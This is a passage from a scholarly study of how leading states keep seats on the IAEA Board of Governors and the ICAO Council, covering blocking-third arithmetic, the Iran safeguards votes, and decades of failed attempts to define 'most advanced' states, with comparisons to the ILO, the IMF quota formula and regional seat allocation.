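Cogan's general explanation of such arrangements is that international organisations run on an "operational constitution", a mixture of formal rules and informal understandings about who gets which position. He opens with the World Bank, whose directors chose an American president in 2005, as they had at every previous appointment since 1946. The United States did not have a majority of the votes, and its candidate's success depended on an old understanding with western European governments. Cogan describes these understandings as "hidden in plain sight", meaning that insiders know them well but nobody announces them.

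Governments can avoid criticism by leaving such an understanding unwritten, and a simple arrangement can work without a text. At ICAO, a rule that gave eleven named states permanent seats would need the support of many of the other 182, and each supporter would have to defend the list at home. It is much easier to let the same eleven stand and then vote for them. An unwritten list is also easier to change. Italy, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all entered Part One without an amendment to Article 50(b). Under the American plan of 1944, admitting the first three would have required a new treaty text that named them.

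Cogan classes Article 50(b) as a formal rule, alongside the IAEA's provision for the ten most advanced states. The custom at ICAO is in how governments use the rule. The Council, on which the leading states sit, recommends the number of Part One places. For most of the period since 1962, that number has matched the number of states expected to stand. Other governments stay out of Part One and lose little by doing so, because they can compete for the remaining seats, of which there were 25 between 2004 and 2019. The leading states have no reason to stand in the later parts, where they would take seats from other states. Both sides benefit, which is probably why the arrangement survived while ICAO's membership roughly doubled.

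Powerful states hold seats this way in many organisations. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council customarily have seats on a range of other UN bodies, and diplomats say that these states, in return, do not seek to chair those bodies. The custom allows for gaps in membership. On the executive board of the World Health Organization, the United States used to sit out a term before standing again, while other permanent members served with fewer breaks and drew complaints about "semi-permanent" seats.

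States sometimes vote against a customary member. In 2001 the United States lost its seat on the UN Commission on Human Rights for the first time, but regained it the following year. In 2003 members of the Organization of American States rejected American candidates for two of its expert bodies, then elected Americans to both within two years. Cogan reads the OAS votes as a protest that ended once the voters had made their point. ICAO departed from its custom in 2022, when Russia failed to win a majority in Part One. Russia lost again in 2025, and both times the Assembly moved the empty seat to Part Three.

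## What a seat gives its holder

A technology seat carries only one vote. How much that vote matters depends on the majority a decision requires and on whether other leading states vote the same way. Governments that hold a seat can also do a good deal in meetings without voting.

### Voting rules

Most decisions of the IAEA Board need a simple majority of the members present and voting, including one of the most serious, a finding that a state has breached its safeguards obligations. The Statute requires a two-thirds majority only for the amount of the budget, but lets the Board extend that requirement to other subjects by simple majority. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Board also needs a two-thirds majority to appoint the Director General, change or suspend the rules, or reopen a decision less than four months old.

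"Present and voting" leaves out members who abstain. If all 35 members vote yes or no, a two-thirds decision needs 24 votes in favour, so twelve members can block it by voting no. If only 22 members vote yes or no, eight can block it.

On the ICAO Council, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Chicago Convention requires a majority of the Council's members for ordinary decisions, which now means 21 of 40 however many attend. Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council to vote for an annex, the type of document that contains ICAO's technical standards. That now means 27 votes, up from 24 when the Council had 36 seats. The Council then sends the annex to all member states, and it takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of them register disapproval. ICAO has 193 members, so stopping a standard that the Council had adopted would take 97 objections.

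### The blocking third

A blocking third is enough votes to defeat a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. If every member votes, that is a third of the seats, rounded down, plus one. The table applies this to both bodies over time, counting designated seats at the IAEA and Part One seats at ICAO. A plus sign in the last column means the holders of technology seats could block a decision with votes to spare.

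| Body | Seats | Technology seats | Votes needed to block | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | 23 | 13 | 8 | +5 |
| IAEA, 1963 | 25 | 13 | 9 | +4 |
| IAEA, 1973 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| IAEA, since 1984 | 35 | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| IAEA, 1999 amendment (not in force) | 43 | 18 | 15 | +3 |
| ICAO, 1947 | 21 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| ICAO, 1962 | 27 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| ICAO, 1974 | 30 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| ICAO, 1980 | 33 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
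| ICAO, 2004 | 36 | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| ICAO, 2026 | 40 | 10 | 14 | −4 |

The designated members of the IAEA Board have always had a blocking third, although from 1973 to 1984 they had no votes to spare. At ICAO the leading air states started with exactly enough votes for a blocking third, but lost it when the Council grew to 27 seats. They have fallen further behind since, because most of the new seats went to the other two parts of the election. Part One, which elects the leading air states, has never had more than eleven seats, and even eleven votes would now be three too few.

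A blocking third can stop a budget or a candidate for Director General, but it can't approve either on its own. The thirteen designated members would need eleven more votes to appoint a Director General if all the remaining members voted against.

These states can stop a decision in one other way, by staying away from the meeting. The Board's quorum is two-thirds of all its members, so if twelve were absent it could not take any decision, even one that needed only a simple majority. This would be a drastic step, since their seats are their main privilege and they would be leaving them empty.

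### Whose third?

In September 1985 the Board discussed a Spanish plan for a 44-member Board. Belgium said the plan might be "the only way out", partly because it kept the "blocking third". Belgium argued that without this, "however regrettable that might seem", no reform had any chance of success. It is unclear from Mayhew's quotation whose blocking third Belgium meant.

The Western states' seats match the number of votes needed to block a decision more closely than those of the designated members, the obvious candidates for a blocking group. On the 35-seat Board, Western Europe had four designated and four elected seats, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had one each. Together they had twelve, exactly enough to block. Spain's plan for 44 seats gave Western Europe eleven, which would have brought the same group to fifteen, again exactly enough. The designated members would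 have had 20. A rival plan that Italy proposed in 1986 also gave the Western group fifteen seats.

Under either reading, Belgium's remark helps explain why earlier proposals failed. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats, all for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. The Board would have had 39 members, with fourteen votes needed to block, while the designated members and the Western states each had twelve. The sponsors later cut their request to two seats, but a Board of 36 would still have required thirteen votes to block, one more than either group had. By contrast, the seat added for China in 1984 left the number of votes needed to block at twelve.

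Opponents of enlargement usually gave other reasons. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would stay efficient, and Canada said that nobody had made the case for more seats. These objections may well have been sincere. Still, Belgium made its remark openly to the Board after eight years of deadlock, and it favoured the Spanish plan, so it had little reason to invent an obstacle.

### How designated members voted on Iran

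A blocking third matters only if its members vote together. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted on whether Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards obligations, after years of investigation into undeclared nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. DW reported that it passed with 19 votes in favour and three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso). Eleven states abstained and two did not vote.

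The Board met behind closed doors, but the news site PanARMENIAN.Net published a list of votes by country in *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). Its totals match DW's. Comparing the list with the IAEA's notice of the thirteen designated members for 2024–25 gives this result:

| | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated members | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
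| Elected members | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The eight designated members in favour were Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia and China voted against, and Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. The eight in favour were thus the United States and its allies, and the other five were the original members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The elected members alone would have passed the resolution 11 to 1, but it would have failed by 14 votes to 11 if all thirteen designated members had opposed it.

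The Board voted on Iran again in June 2026, when it called for information about Iran's nuclear material and access to it, by 21 votes to 3 with ten abstentions, according to Newsday. On 9 September 2026 it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The same four Western states proposed both resolutions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against both. At least four of the thirteen designated members therefore supported each resolution, and two, Russia and China, opposed it. The diplomats who described these closed meetings to reporters did not name the abstaining states, so a full count like the one for 2025 is not possible.

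Iran may be an unusually hard test, because few subjects divide the big powers more sharply. The designated members might find it easier to unite over the budget, where they could use their blocking third. But governments have long seen the Board as divided by political camp rather than between designated and elected members. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". In the 1980s the United States warned that a Board of 44 would depend more on bargaining among its three broad political groupings.

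The September 2026 vote also shows how much weaker a seat is than a veto. Russia and China had only two of the Board's 35 votes and lost heavily. Both can veto action by the Security Council, which is therefore unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council did act when the Board reported Iran in 2006, demanding that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and later imposing sanctions.

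A seat does not guarantee a vote. Paraguay and Venezuela had lost their voting rights at the time of the June 2025 resolution, and one member could not vote in September 2026 because it was behind on its dues, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### Influence without a vote

Most of a Board member's influence comes before any vote. When the September 2026 resolution passed, Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted it "nonconsensually". The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that this meant the Board had voted on the resolution instead of adopting it without objection. When a body tries to avoid votes, a member can often get a text changed just by being ready to object.

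The Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise, and other states can attend only if it invites them. Its members receive the draft budget and other important papers at least 45 days before discussing them. They approve safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page, and they consider membership applications.

Any IAEA member can ask for an item to go on the Board's provisional agenda, even without a Board seat, but the Board can delete or postpone it. A Board member can call a meeting on any subject, while other states can do so only for urgent matters connected with inspections.

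Elected members have all these advantages too, but only for two years at a time. Designated members can keep working on the same subject for much longer. The four states that proposed the Iran resolutions were on the Board throughout the fifteen months between the first resolution and the third. About half of the elected members left the Board in September 2025, while twelve of the thirteen designated members stayed.

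The only change among the designated members was that the Netherlands replaced Belgium. The Netherlands had held an elected seat the year before and Belgium then took one, so the two countries swapped categories, much as Argentina and Brazil do, and both stayed on the Board. This swap makes it more likely that Western Europe's fourth designated seat changes hands by arrangement.

Continuous membership matters particularly when the Board appoints a Director General, who serves a four-year term. A state that always has a seat takes part in all nine appointments or reappointments over 36 years. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that states from Africa and from the Middle East and South Asia waited on average more than nine years for a seat. A state that sits for two years in every nine would take part in about two of the nine appointments. In the others, it could take part only through the General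 Conference, which can approve or reject the Board's choice but can't put forward its own.

The ICAO Council elects its President every three years and appoints the Secretary General. Experience may count for more there than at the IAEA because of the Council's long sessions and committee work. ICAO expects the four states elected in November 2026 to have representatives in Montréal by February 2027, and their terms run only until the 2028 election. A state that has been on the Council since 1947 already has an office, experienced staff and colleagues on every committee.

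Non-members can take part in Council discussions that especially affect their interests, under Article 53 of the Convention, but they can't vote. This gives some protection to a state that objects to a particular proposal. It is less useful for shaping general standards, which affect nearly every state but may not affect any one of them especially.

### What states will accept instead of a full seat

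The IAEA Board has tried giving states a place without a vote. In 1961 the General Conference again failed to elect an African candidate, although it had just approved more seats for Africa and the Middle East. The United Kingdom proposed inviting two African states to take part in the Board's work with all the rights of members except a vote. A few members objected to this as "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia accepted and took their places after the 1962 General Conference. They evidently thought taking part was worthwhile even without a vote. But the arrangement was a substitute for proper representation, and African states continued to press for more elected seats.

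In 1988 the Board opened its technical assistance committee and its administrative and budget committee to non-members, which it could do without amending the Statute. This was the only concrete result of a working group that had spent a year on the Board's composition. Non-members could now follow the committees' detailed work, but the Board still made the final decisions.

Some states might not want a full seat. The United Kingdom argued in 1977 that many would be reluctant to take on the extra work, and the shortage of candidates for the ICAO Council in 1950 gives this some support. More recent candidate numbers are harder to interpret. In 2019 fourteen states competed for the thirteen places in Part Three, but some neighbouring countries had already agreed to take turns. Under these agreements, the state on the Council can include officials from other countries in its subregion in its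 delegation, so those countries have a presence in Montréal between their own turns.

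## Who counts as most advanced or most important

Neither treaty defines its test. The IAEA Statute requires the Board to identify the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and adds only that the production of source materials counts. The Chicago Convention does not explain "chief importance in air transport". ICAO's members have mostly not tried to define the phrase, but the IAEA's members spent almost thirty years trying to define theirs. They produced a list of about seventy indicators but could not agree how much each should count.

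### Counting reactors

In 1956 Belgium argued that uranium producers had a right to seats on the Board. By 1969 it had lost the Congo's uranium and wanted a different test. According to Mayhew, Belgium told the committee reviewing Article VI that the Board should consider not only general technological advancement but also installed nuclear generating capacity and the fuel cycle, meaning the processes that turn ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use. Belgium had a reprocessing plant at Mol and was about to build large power reactors.

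Its written proposal of May 1969 had three categories of seats. The first two were based on generating capacity and fuel-cycle activity, which were fairly easy to measure. The third was for states with "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology", which could have covered almost any country with a research reactor. The amendment that passed in 1970 kept the old wording.

In February 1982 Sweden's governor told the Board that Sweden was entitled to a designated seat because of its advancement in nuclear energy, and that the Board should apply the article "as it stood, not in accordance with tradition". The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1982) does not show him offering any figures. There was no agreed measure of advancement, so later speakers that day did not need to answer his claim, and none took it up.

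Spain complained at the same meeting that the article limited how many advanced states could have designated seats. In June it proposed giving these seats to the states with "the greatest nuclear power generating capacity" at the end of the previous year, based on figures the agency had verified. The number of designated seats would rise with the agency's membership, and Spain expected it to grow from 12 at the time to 20 in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

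Generating capacity is easy to check, but it measures only part of what the Statute describes. A country that buys a reactor from abroad gets the same credit as one that designs and builds its own. Australia, a designated member since 1957, has never had a nuclear power station and would have scored zero despite its uranium mines. Spain was building several nuclear power stations in 1982, so it stood to gain from its own test about as much as Belgium had from Belgium's.

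Developing countries largely ignored the Spanish plan because they were asking for more elected seats. They also distrusted the idea that technical strength should decide representation. In 1977 the United States had said that nuclear advancement and financial support for the agency should count alongside geography. Bangladesh replied that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". By 1983, Mayhew notes, the United States had stopped mentioning money but still wanted technology to count.

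### Six ways to divide the seats

Argentina offered some algebra in 1987, which appears in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*. It assumed that the Board should have at most a third of the agency's members, and that about 40 per cent of the seats should go to advanced states. Every region would have at least one of these seats and no region could have half of them. The remaining 60 per cent would go to the regions in proportion to the number of members they had left. If *T* is the agency's total membership, the number of elected seats per remaining member is

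*n* = (0.6 × *T*/3) ÷ (*T* − 0.4 × *T*/3) ≈ 0.23

which Argentina rounded up to a quarter to make the sums easier. A region with 24 members still without a seat would therefore get about six elected seats.

This settled how many seats each region should have, but not which countries should fill the seats for advanced states, because Argentina's draft article simply required the Board to designate the "most advanced" in each region.

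A second working group, which reported in 1988, compared six possible bases for sharing out the seats:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- the production of source materials
- assessed contributions, meaning each state's compulsory share of the budget

No area could accept all six factors, because they favour different areas. Counting states would favour Africa, and counting people would favour the areas containing India and China. Nuclear power and budget contributions would favour the industrial countries, while uranium production would favour Canada, Australia and parts of Africa. Mayhew quotes the group's analysis as finding "futility" in using any single factor as the "touchstone" for an ideal Board.

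In its resolution of 23 September 1988, the General Conference requested only another informal working group to keep examining proposals (IAEA, *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, 1988). It did not ask for a combination of several factors, although that was the obvious next step.

### What governments wanted to count

By the early 1990s some members were openly questioning how the Board chose which members to designate. In June 1994 the Board asked a working group whether its practice of designating members in alphabetical order complied with the Statute. An alphabetical list does not show which states were designated as among the world's ten most advanced and which as the leaders of their areas.

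The agency had also invited all members to comment on Article VI. The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1994) reproduces the 24 replies that had arrived by late July. Chile called the criteria "vague" and lacking in transparency. South Korea agreed and suggested choosing the states most advanced in designing, building and operating nuclear power plants and in the fuel cycle. It also wanted contributions to the agency to count. Ukraine asked the Board to consider the level of nuclear power development and pointed out that it had 14 reactors and ranked second only to Russia among the former Soviet republics in nuclear electricity.

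India's list included scientific and technical staff, the number of nuclear installations and expertise across the whole fuel cycle. For Board membership in general, India added population and gross domestic product. Egypt, which had no nuclear power station, proposed considering a state's contribution to international peace, its political role in its region and whether it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Mexico mentioned support for regional disarmament and paying dues on time. Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, wanted criteria that matched the IAEA's Statute, which is eleven years older than the treaty.

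Nearly every government chose a measure by which it did well, though that doesn't make the measures wrong. South Korea's is probably the closest to the ordinary meaning of "most advanced", and Egypt's is the furthest from it. But an expert group would predictably have trouble combining them.

Most of the designated members that replied said less about indicators. The United States wanted no change in membership for the time being. Britain called for members committed to "encouraging the development" of nuclear technology, which is a much looser test than being among the ten most advanced. France, however, restated the Statute's criterion and said that the question could not be "evaded or ignored". Others in the working group saw no reason to change a method that they believed had worked well for many years.

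### The 1989 scoring scheme

In May 1995 Belgium gave a new consultative group a paper showing that experts had been scoring states for years. The paper set out criteria that the specialists Aamodt, Binner and Böhm had drawn up in 1989 by revising a 1977 assessment by Goldschmidt, Häfele and Marshall. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) includes the full scheme. The assessors gave each state a mark of up to seven on each of seven items, multiplied each mark by the item's weight and added up the results, for a maximum score of 217.

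| Item | What it included | Weight | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy and industry | Nuclear share of power production; ability to design, build and run plants; reactor exports | 7 | 49 |
| Fuel cycle | Enrichment, fuel manufacture, reprocessing, plutonium recycling, waste management | 7 | 49 |
| Safety and radiation protection | Safety research, plant safety features, staff training, nuclear law | 5 | 35 |
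| Research | Support for present industry, advanced reactors, fusion | 5 | 35 |
| International collaboration | Help with safeguards, exports, training of foreigners, extra contributions to the IAEA | 3 | 21 |
| Other applications | Medicine, food preservation, agriculture, industry, hydrology, mineral exploration | 3 | 21 |
| Natural uranium | Production, prospecting, processing of low-grade ore | 1 | 7 |

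A state could earn only 7 of the 217 points, about 3 per cent, for uranium, even though the production of source materials is the one activity the Statute specifically mentions. This was also very different from Belgium's position in 1956. Extra contributions to the agency earned some credit, although Denmark and Iran had failed to get contributions into the Statute when it was negotiated.

The 1989 version allowed for suggestions from "countries competing for designation", so the scheme was probably meant for real contests. The 1977 assessors were prominent nuclear scientists from France, West Germany and Britain. Those countries' seats were secure, so the contest was probably for Western Europe's fourth designated seat.

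The guidelines also said that states with close total marks should be considered essentially equal. That was sensible, given how much judgement went into each mark. But two states could then be tied for one seat, and the choice between them would still require bargaining.

The Philippines submitted a rival list of thirteen criteria, written by Carlito Aleta, the director of its nuclear research institute. Aleta excluded the ability to make nuclear weapons because the agency deals with peaceful uses. Many of the suggested measures adjusted for a country's size, such as nuclear medicine centres per million people and research spending as a share of national income. One would have given high marks to a country with a working repository for high-level waste, which no country had in 1995. A year earlier, the Philippines had told the agency that designation was "outmoded and undemocratic" and that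 the General Conference should elect the whole Board.

The consultative group did not agree on either paper and decided that alphabetical designation was satisfactory "at least for the time being". Five delegations supported adding two places for globally advanced states and one more designated seat that would rotate among five areas. South Korea and Ukraine would fill the two places under a gentlemen's agreement.

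### Seventy indicators and no weights

The Board then set up an expert group, which two Japanese ambassadors chaired in turn from 1995 to 1997. Its list of indicators, in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has seven headings. The group marked which indicators it could count with suitable statistics and which would need a yes-or-no answer or a grade.

| Heading | Examples that could be counted | Examples that needed a grade or a yes/no answer |
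|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Number of power reactors, total capacity, capacity per head, operating experience, research reactors | Ability to design, build, upgrade and decommission reactors; manufacture of major components |
| Source materials and fuel cycle | Production of uranium, enriched uranium, fuel and heavy water; tonnes reprocessed | Exploration, plutonium recycling, waste treatment and storage |
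| Radiation protection and safety | – | Independent regulator, use of IAEA safety standards, monitoring, staff training |
| Research and development | Papers, budget, researchers with doctorates, patents | University activity, an internationally recognised programme |
| Nuclear applications | Radioisotopes produced and used, authorised facilities | Uses in medicine, agriculture, hydrology, geology and industry |
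| International collaboration | Training courses, foreign trainees, experts supplied, payments to the IAEA | – |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | – | Membership of the NPT, comprehensive safeguards agreement, export guidelines |

The experts were divided over whether to include financial contributions and the whole of the last heading, probably because of which countries would have scored poorly. India was outside the NPT, and so was Brazil until 1998, yet both were regular members of the Board. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) do not have comprehensive safeguards agreements, because the NPT doesn't require them to, so they would have scored poorly if that indicator were applied strictly. The experts also listed commitment to "universal nuclear disarmament", but admitted that it would be difficult to evaluate.

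The Board's chairman reported "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but no agreement on how to weight them. To see why the weights were so much harder to agree on, suppose three states compete for one seat, and experts score each out of ten on nuclear power and on the fuel cycle.

| State | Nuclear power | Fuel cycle | Score with power at 70%, fuel cycle at 30% | Score with power at 30%, fuel cycle at 70% |
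|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | **7.2** | 4.8 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | **7.5** |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

State A wins under the first set of weights and State B under the second, although their marks are the same in both cases. With equal weights, State C wins with 7.0, against 6.5 for B and 6.0 for A. C wins whenever nuclear power counts for more than 40 per cent and less than two-thirds of the total.

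All three governments can accept both indicators. But once they know their scores, each can work out which weights it needs to win the seat, so when they debate the weights they will in effect be debating who gets it. States also agree more easily on a long list of indicators, because each can find something on it that helps its case.

The chairman doubted that agreement on weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible". He proposed that the Board use the unweighted list as guidelines. He also wanted to stop ranking states worldwide and give each area a fixed number of designated seats, so that the Board would not have to compare, for example, a Dutch enrichment plant with South Korean power stations. But he had tied these ideas to a larger package on the Board's membership, and the guidelines failed when that package did.

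### Evidence of importance in air transport

At ICAO each candidate chooses which ballot to enter, so standing in Part One is in effect a claim to be of chief importance. Governments usually support their candidacies by citing their passenger and cargo traffic, the size of their airlines' fleets, their airports, the airspace they manage and the experts or money they give to ICAO. ICAO's election rules set no entry test, so governments choose which figures to cite, and voters can ignore them.

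The choice of measure matters as much at ICAO as it does at the IAEA. The United Arab Emirates ranks far above Italy in traffic carried by national airlines, because Emirates and Etihad carry huge numbers of people between other countries, but Italy's airports handle more passengers. Italy, but not the United Arab Emirates, has long sat in Part One of the ICAO Council. A test based on manufacturing would help Brazil, home of the aircraft maker Embraer, and one based on airspace would help Australia, which manages the airspace over a vast area of ocean.

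China's move from Part Two to Part One suggests that voters and candidates were not applying a threshold. China stood in Part Two at every election from 1974 to 1998, while its air traffic grew enormously. It entered Part One in 2004, just as the Assembly raised the number of places in that part from ten to eleven. China had certainly become important enough by then, but the timing probably had more to do with the extra place than with reaching any particular number of passengers.

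ICAO's members have agreed on a numerical measure of a state's importance, but they use it to share out the budget and have left it out of the rules for Council seats. Most of a state's contribution depends on its capacity to pay, but a quarter depends on its "interest and importance in civil aviation". ICAO measures this by the carrying capacity that the state's airlines offer, in tonne-kilometres, and gives international services more weight than domestic ones.

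One advantage of using the same measure for elections is that a state that wanted a higher score would also have to pay more. But the measure counts only airlines, so it would give no credit for aircraft manufacture, busy airports used by foreign carriers, or air traffic control. Several states now in Part One would have good reason to oppose it.

### India's challenge at the International Labour Organization

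The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, faced this problem before the IAEA or ICAO existed. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 gave governments twelve seats on its Governing Body and reserved eight for the members "of the chief industrial importance". The treaty did not define the phrase, but it assigned disputes about it to the Council of the League of Nations, the political organisation founded at the same time.

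A committee preparing the first ILO conference drew up a list of eight states using statistics such as industrial workers, mechanical power, railways and shipping. The list left out India, which protested. Some of the statistics were relative to population or area, which made a country as large as India look unimportant. India argued that its industrial workforce and railways were among the largest in the world. In 1922 the League Council ruled in its favour and approved a list of Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy and Japan.

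India could win because it could take its complaint to a separate body, the League Council, which had to answer a specific question. The Council was hardly neutral, since Britain, France, Italy and Japan were permanent members and were also on the list. When Sweden claimed a designated seat at the IAEA sixty years later, it had to argue its case before the Board whose membership it was disputing. The ILO's present constitution still provides a form of review. An impartial committee considers questions about the selection before the Governing Body decides, and a state can appeal to the full conference.

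### The IMF's formula

The IMF has what the IAEA's experts failed to produce, an agreed list of indicators with agreed weights. Since 2008 it has calculated a guide to each member's quota, which largely determines its votes, from four shares of world totals:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Openness measures payments to and from the rest of the world, variability measures how much a country's external receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of the largest economies, and the IMF then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. A country with 10 per cent of world GDP, 6 per cent of openness,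 4 per cent of variability and 2 per cent of reserves would get 7.5 per cent before these last two steps.

The weights were negotiated. Adjusting GDP for prices helps emerging economies, whose goods and services tend to be cheaper, while counting openness helps smaller trading countries, including many in Europe. The formula's results are not binding. Changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which has more than 15 per cent, can block any change. China's actual share is about 6.4 per cent, roughly half of what the formula gives it. In December 2023 the members approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas that left every member's share unchanged.

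The IMF's members may have been able to agree on weights only because they didn't have to follow the results. Quotas are also easier to divide than seats. A small change in a weight moves an IMF quota by a fraction of a percentage point, but at the IAEA a state could lose its whole seat. The formula still lets China point to a number that other members have accepted and say how far it is under-represented, which South Korea cannot do at the IAEA.

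### What vagueness costs and what it makes possible

The lack of clear criteria has particularly disadvantaged South Korea, which asked for clearer ones in 1994. It has since become an exporter of nuclear power stations and has more than two dozen reactors at home. But for 2025–26 the Board designated the Netherlands, which has one power reactor, a large enrichment plant and an important research reactor. Nobody can prove that this choice was wrong, and it might even be right if enrichment is given enough weight. The Board didn't have to choose any weights or explain its decision, and the uncertainty benefited the states already on it.

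The vague wording has also spared the IAEA from having to rank countries. Belgium and the Netherlands can alternate in a seat, as can Argentina and Brazil, without anyone publishing a ranking of the two. The Board could make room for China in 1984 without first deciding whether it was more advanced than Italy. These arrangements interpret the Statute loosely, but they have kept many governments involved in the Board's work.

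A precise formula would also have become outdated. If the negotiators of 1956 had written one, it would probably have given heavy weight to uranium production. The 1989 scheme gave credit for recycling plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, but within a decade the United States, Britain, Germany and France had all closed or abandoned major breeder projects. If the weights had been in the Statute, correcting them would have required an amendment, which the states they favoured would have had strong reason to resist.

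The chairman's 1997 idea of publishing a list of unweighted indicators would have avoided most of these problems. The Board could still have used its judgement, and states could still have taken turns. But a country like Sweden or South Korea would have known what evidence to bring, and the Board would have found it harder to ignore that country's claim.

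## Regional guarantees and the states they leave out

Both organisations balance the seats for technologically leading states with seats allocated by geography. At the IAEA, a state can win an elected seat only through one of eight area groups, and for decades these groups excluded Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer. ICAO lets any member stand for a geographic seat, so small neighbouring states mostly take turns holding one.

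### The eight areas of the IAEA

The Statute protects regional representation by reserving designated seats for area leaders outside the world's top ten and by dividing the elected seats by area. It assigns 20 of the 22 elected seats to particular areas, and groups of areas share the other two. Both are open to states from the Middle East and South Asia and to those from South East Asia and the Pacific. Far Eastern states can also hold one of them, and African states the other.

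| Area | Designated members, 2025–26 | Elected seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 | 6 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 | 5 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 | 3 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 | 2 |
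| Far East | China, Japan | 1 | 3 |
| Shared between areas | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 | 35 |

These guarantees are far from proportional to membership. About a third of the agency's members belong to the African group, yet Africa has five of the 35 seats, or six when it holds a shared one. The Far East group had eight members at the end of 2025 and has three seats, sometimes four. Africa was also underrepresented in 1977, when it had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but 15 per cent of the seats.

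### Africa and the Middle East, 1956 to 1963

Under the original Statute, Africa and the Middle East formed a single area. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule, and a Ghanaian delegate later recalled that until about 1957 the continent "had been all but non-existent" for the rest of the world. The area had one elected seat in addition to South Africa's designated seat. Every other area except North America also had one elected seat, which left three of the ten elected seats unassigned. Diplomats called these the floating seats.

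At the 1956 conference on the Statute, Liberia proposed splitting the combined area of Africa and the Middle East so that each would have an elected seat. The conference voted this down. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria then asked for two guaranteed seats for the combined area, and Mexico warned that Latin America would want a similar promise. Their amendment also failed. According to South Africa, the vote was tied.

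The negotiating states had blocked any change to their draft, but some of them believed they had already agreed privately which regions would get the floating seats. In a 1961 statement to the Board, quoted by Mayhew, South Africa's delegation described this "gentleman's agreement", under which two of the seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. The agreement was unwritten, and some governments did not consider themselves bound by it.

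The understanding failed at the first election, in October 1957. Egypt won the seat reserved for Africa and the Middle East, and Morocco stood for a floating seat, but the General Conference gave the floating seats to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. Latin America received both of the seats it had been promised, but Africa and the Middle East did not get its promised floating seat. South Africa said that this had created "a psychological situation of mistrust".

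Another unwritten custom, at ICAO, later kept the same air powers in Part One for decades. It probably lasted because governments had good reasons to keep the air powers on the Council, whereas they could pass over Morocco with little consequence.

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa suggested two more elected seats, both for that area. Argentina feared that Latin America would lose out and suggested two more designated seats instead, one for Latin America and one for Africa and the Middle East. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the Board equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Iraq and Mexico then proposed twelve elected seats, with three reserved for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East. Every Board member except Argentina supported this,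 although Canada did so "without enthusiasm".

The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation in 1961 but rejected an African candidate for the Board at the same session. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". Critics had some reason to call the non-voting places for Ghana and Tunisia "second-class membership", because the 1962 General Conference also failed to elect an African state. Ghana and Tunisia were then the only African states besides South Africa taking part in the Board's work.

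The amendment came into force in February 1963. That autumn the Congo, Iran and Morocco took the three reserved seats, six years after Morocco's defeat.

### Groups that choose their own members

The Statute names the eight areas but does not list the states in each. Negotiators considered such a list in 1956 but dropped the idea. The Statute also provides no procedure for assigning states to areas, as the General Conference acknowledged in a resolution (IAEA, 2023).

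In practice, each area has a regional group that nominates candidates for its elected seats and usually agrees in advance whose turn it is. The group also decides which states to admit. The agency's staff have no say in this, and the group does not have to accept a neighbouring state. According to Mayhew, a group can also include states from outside its region.

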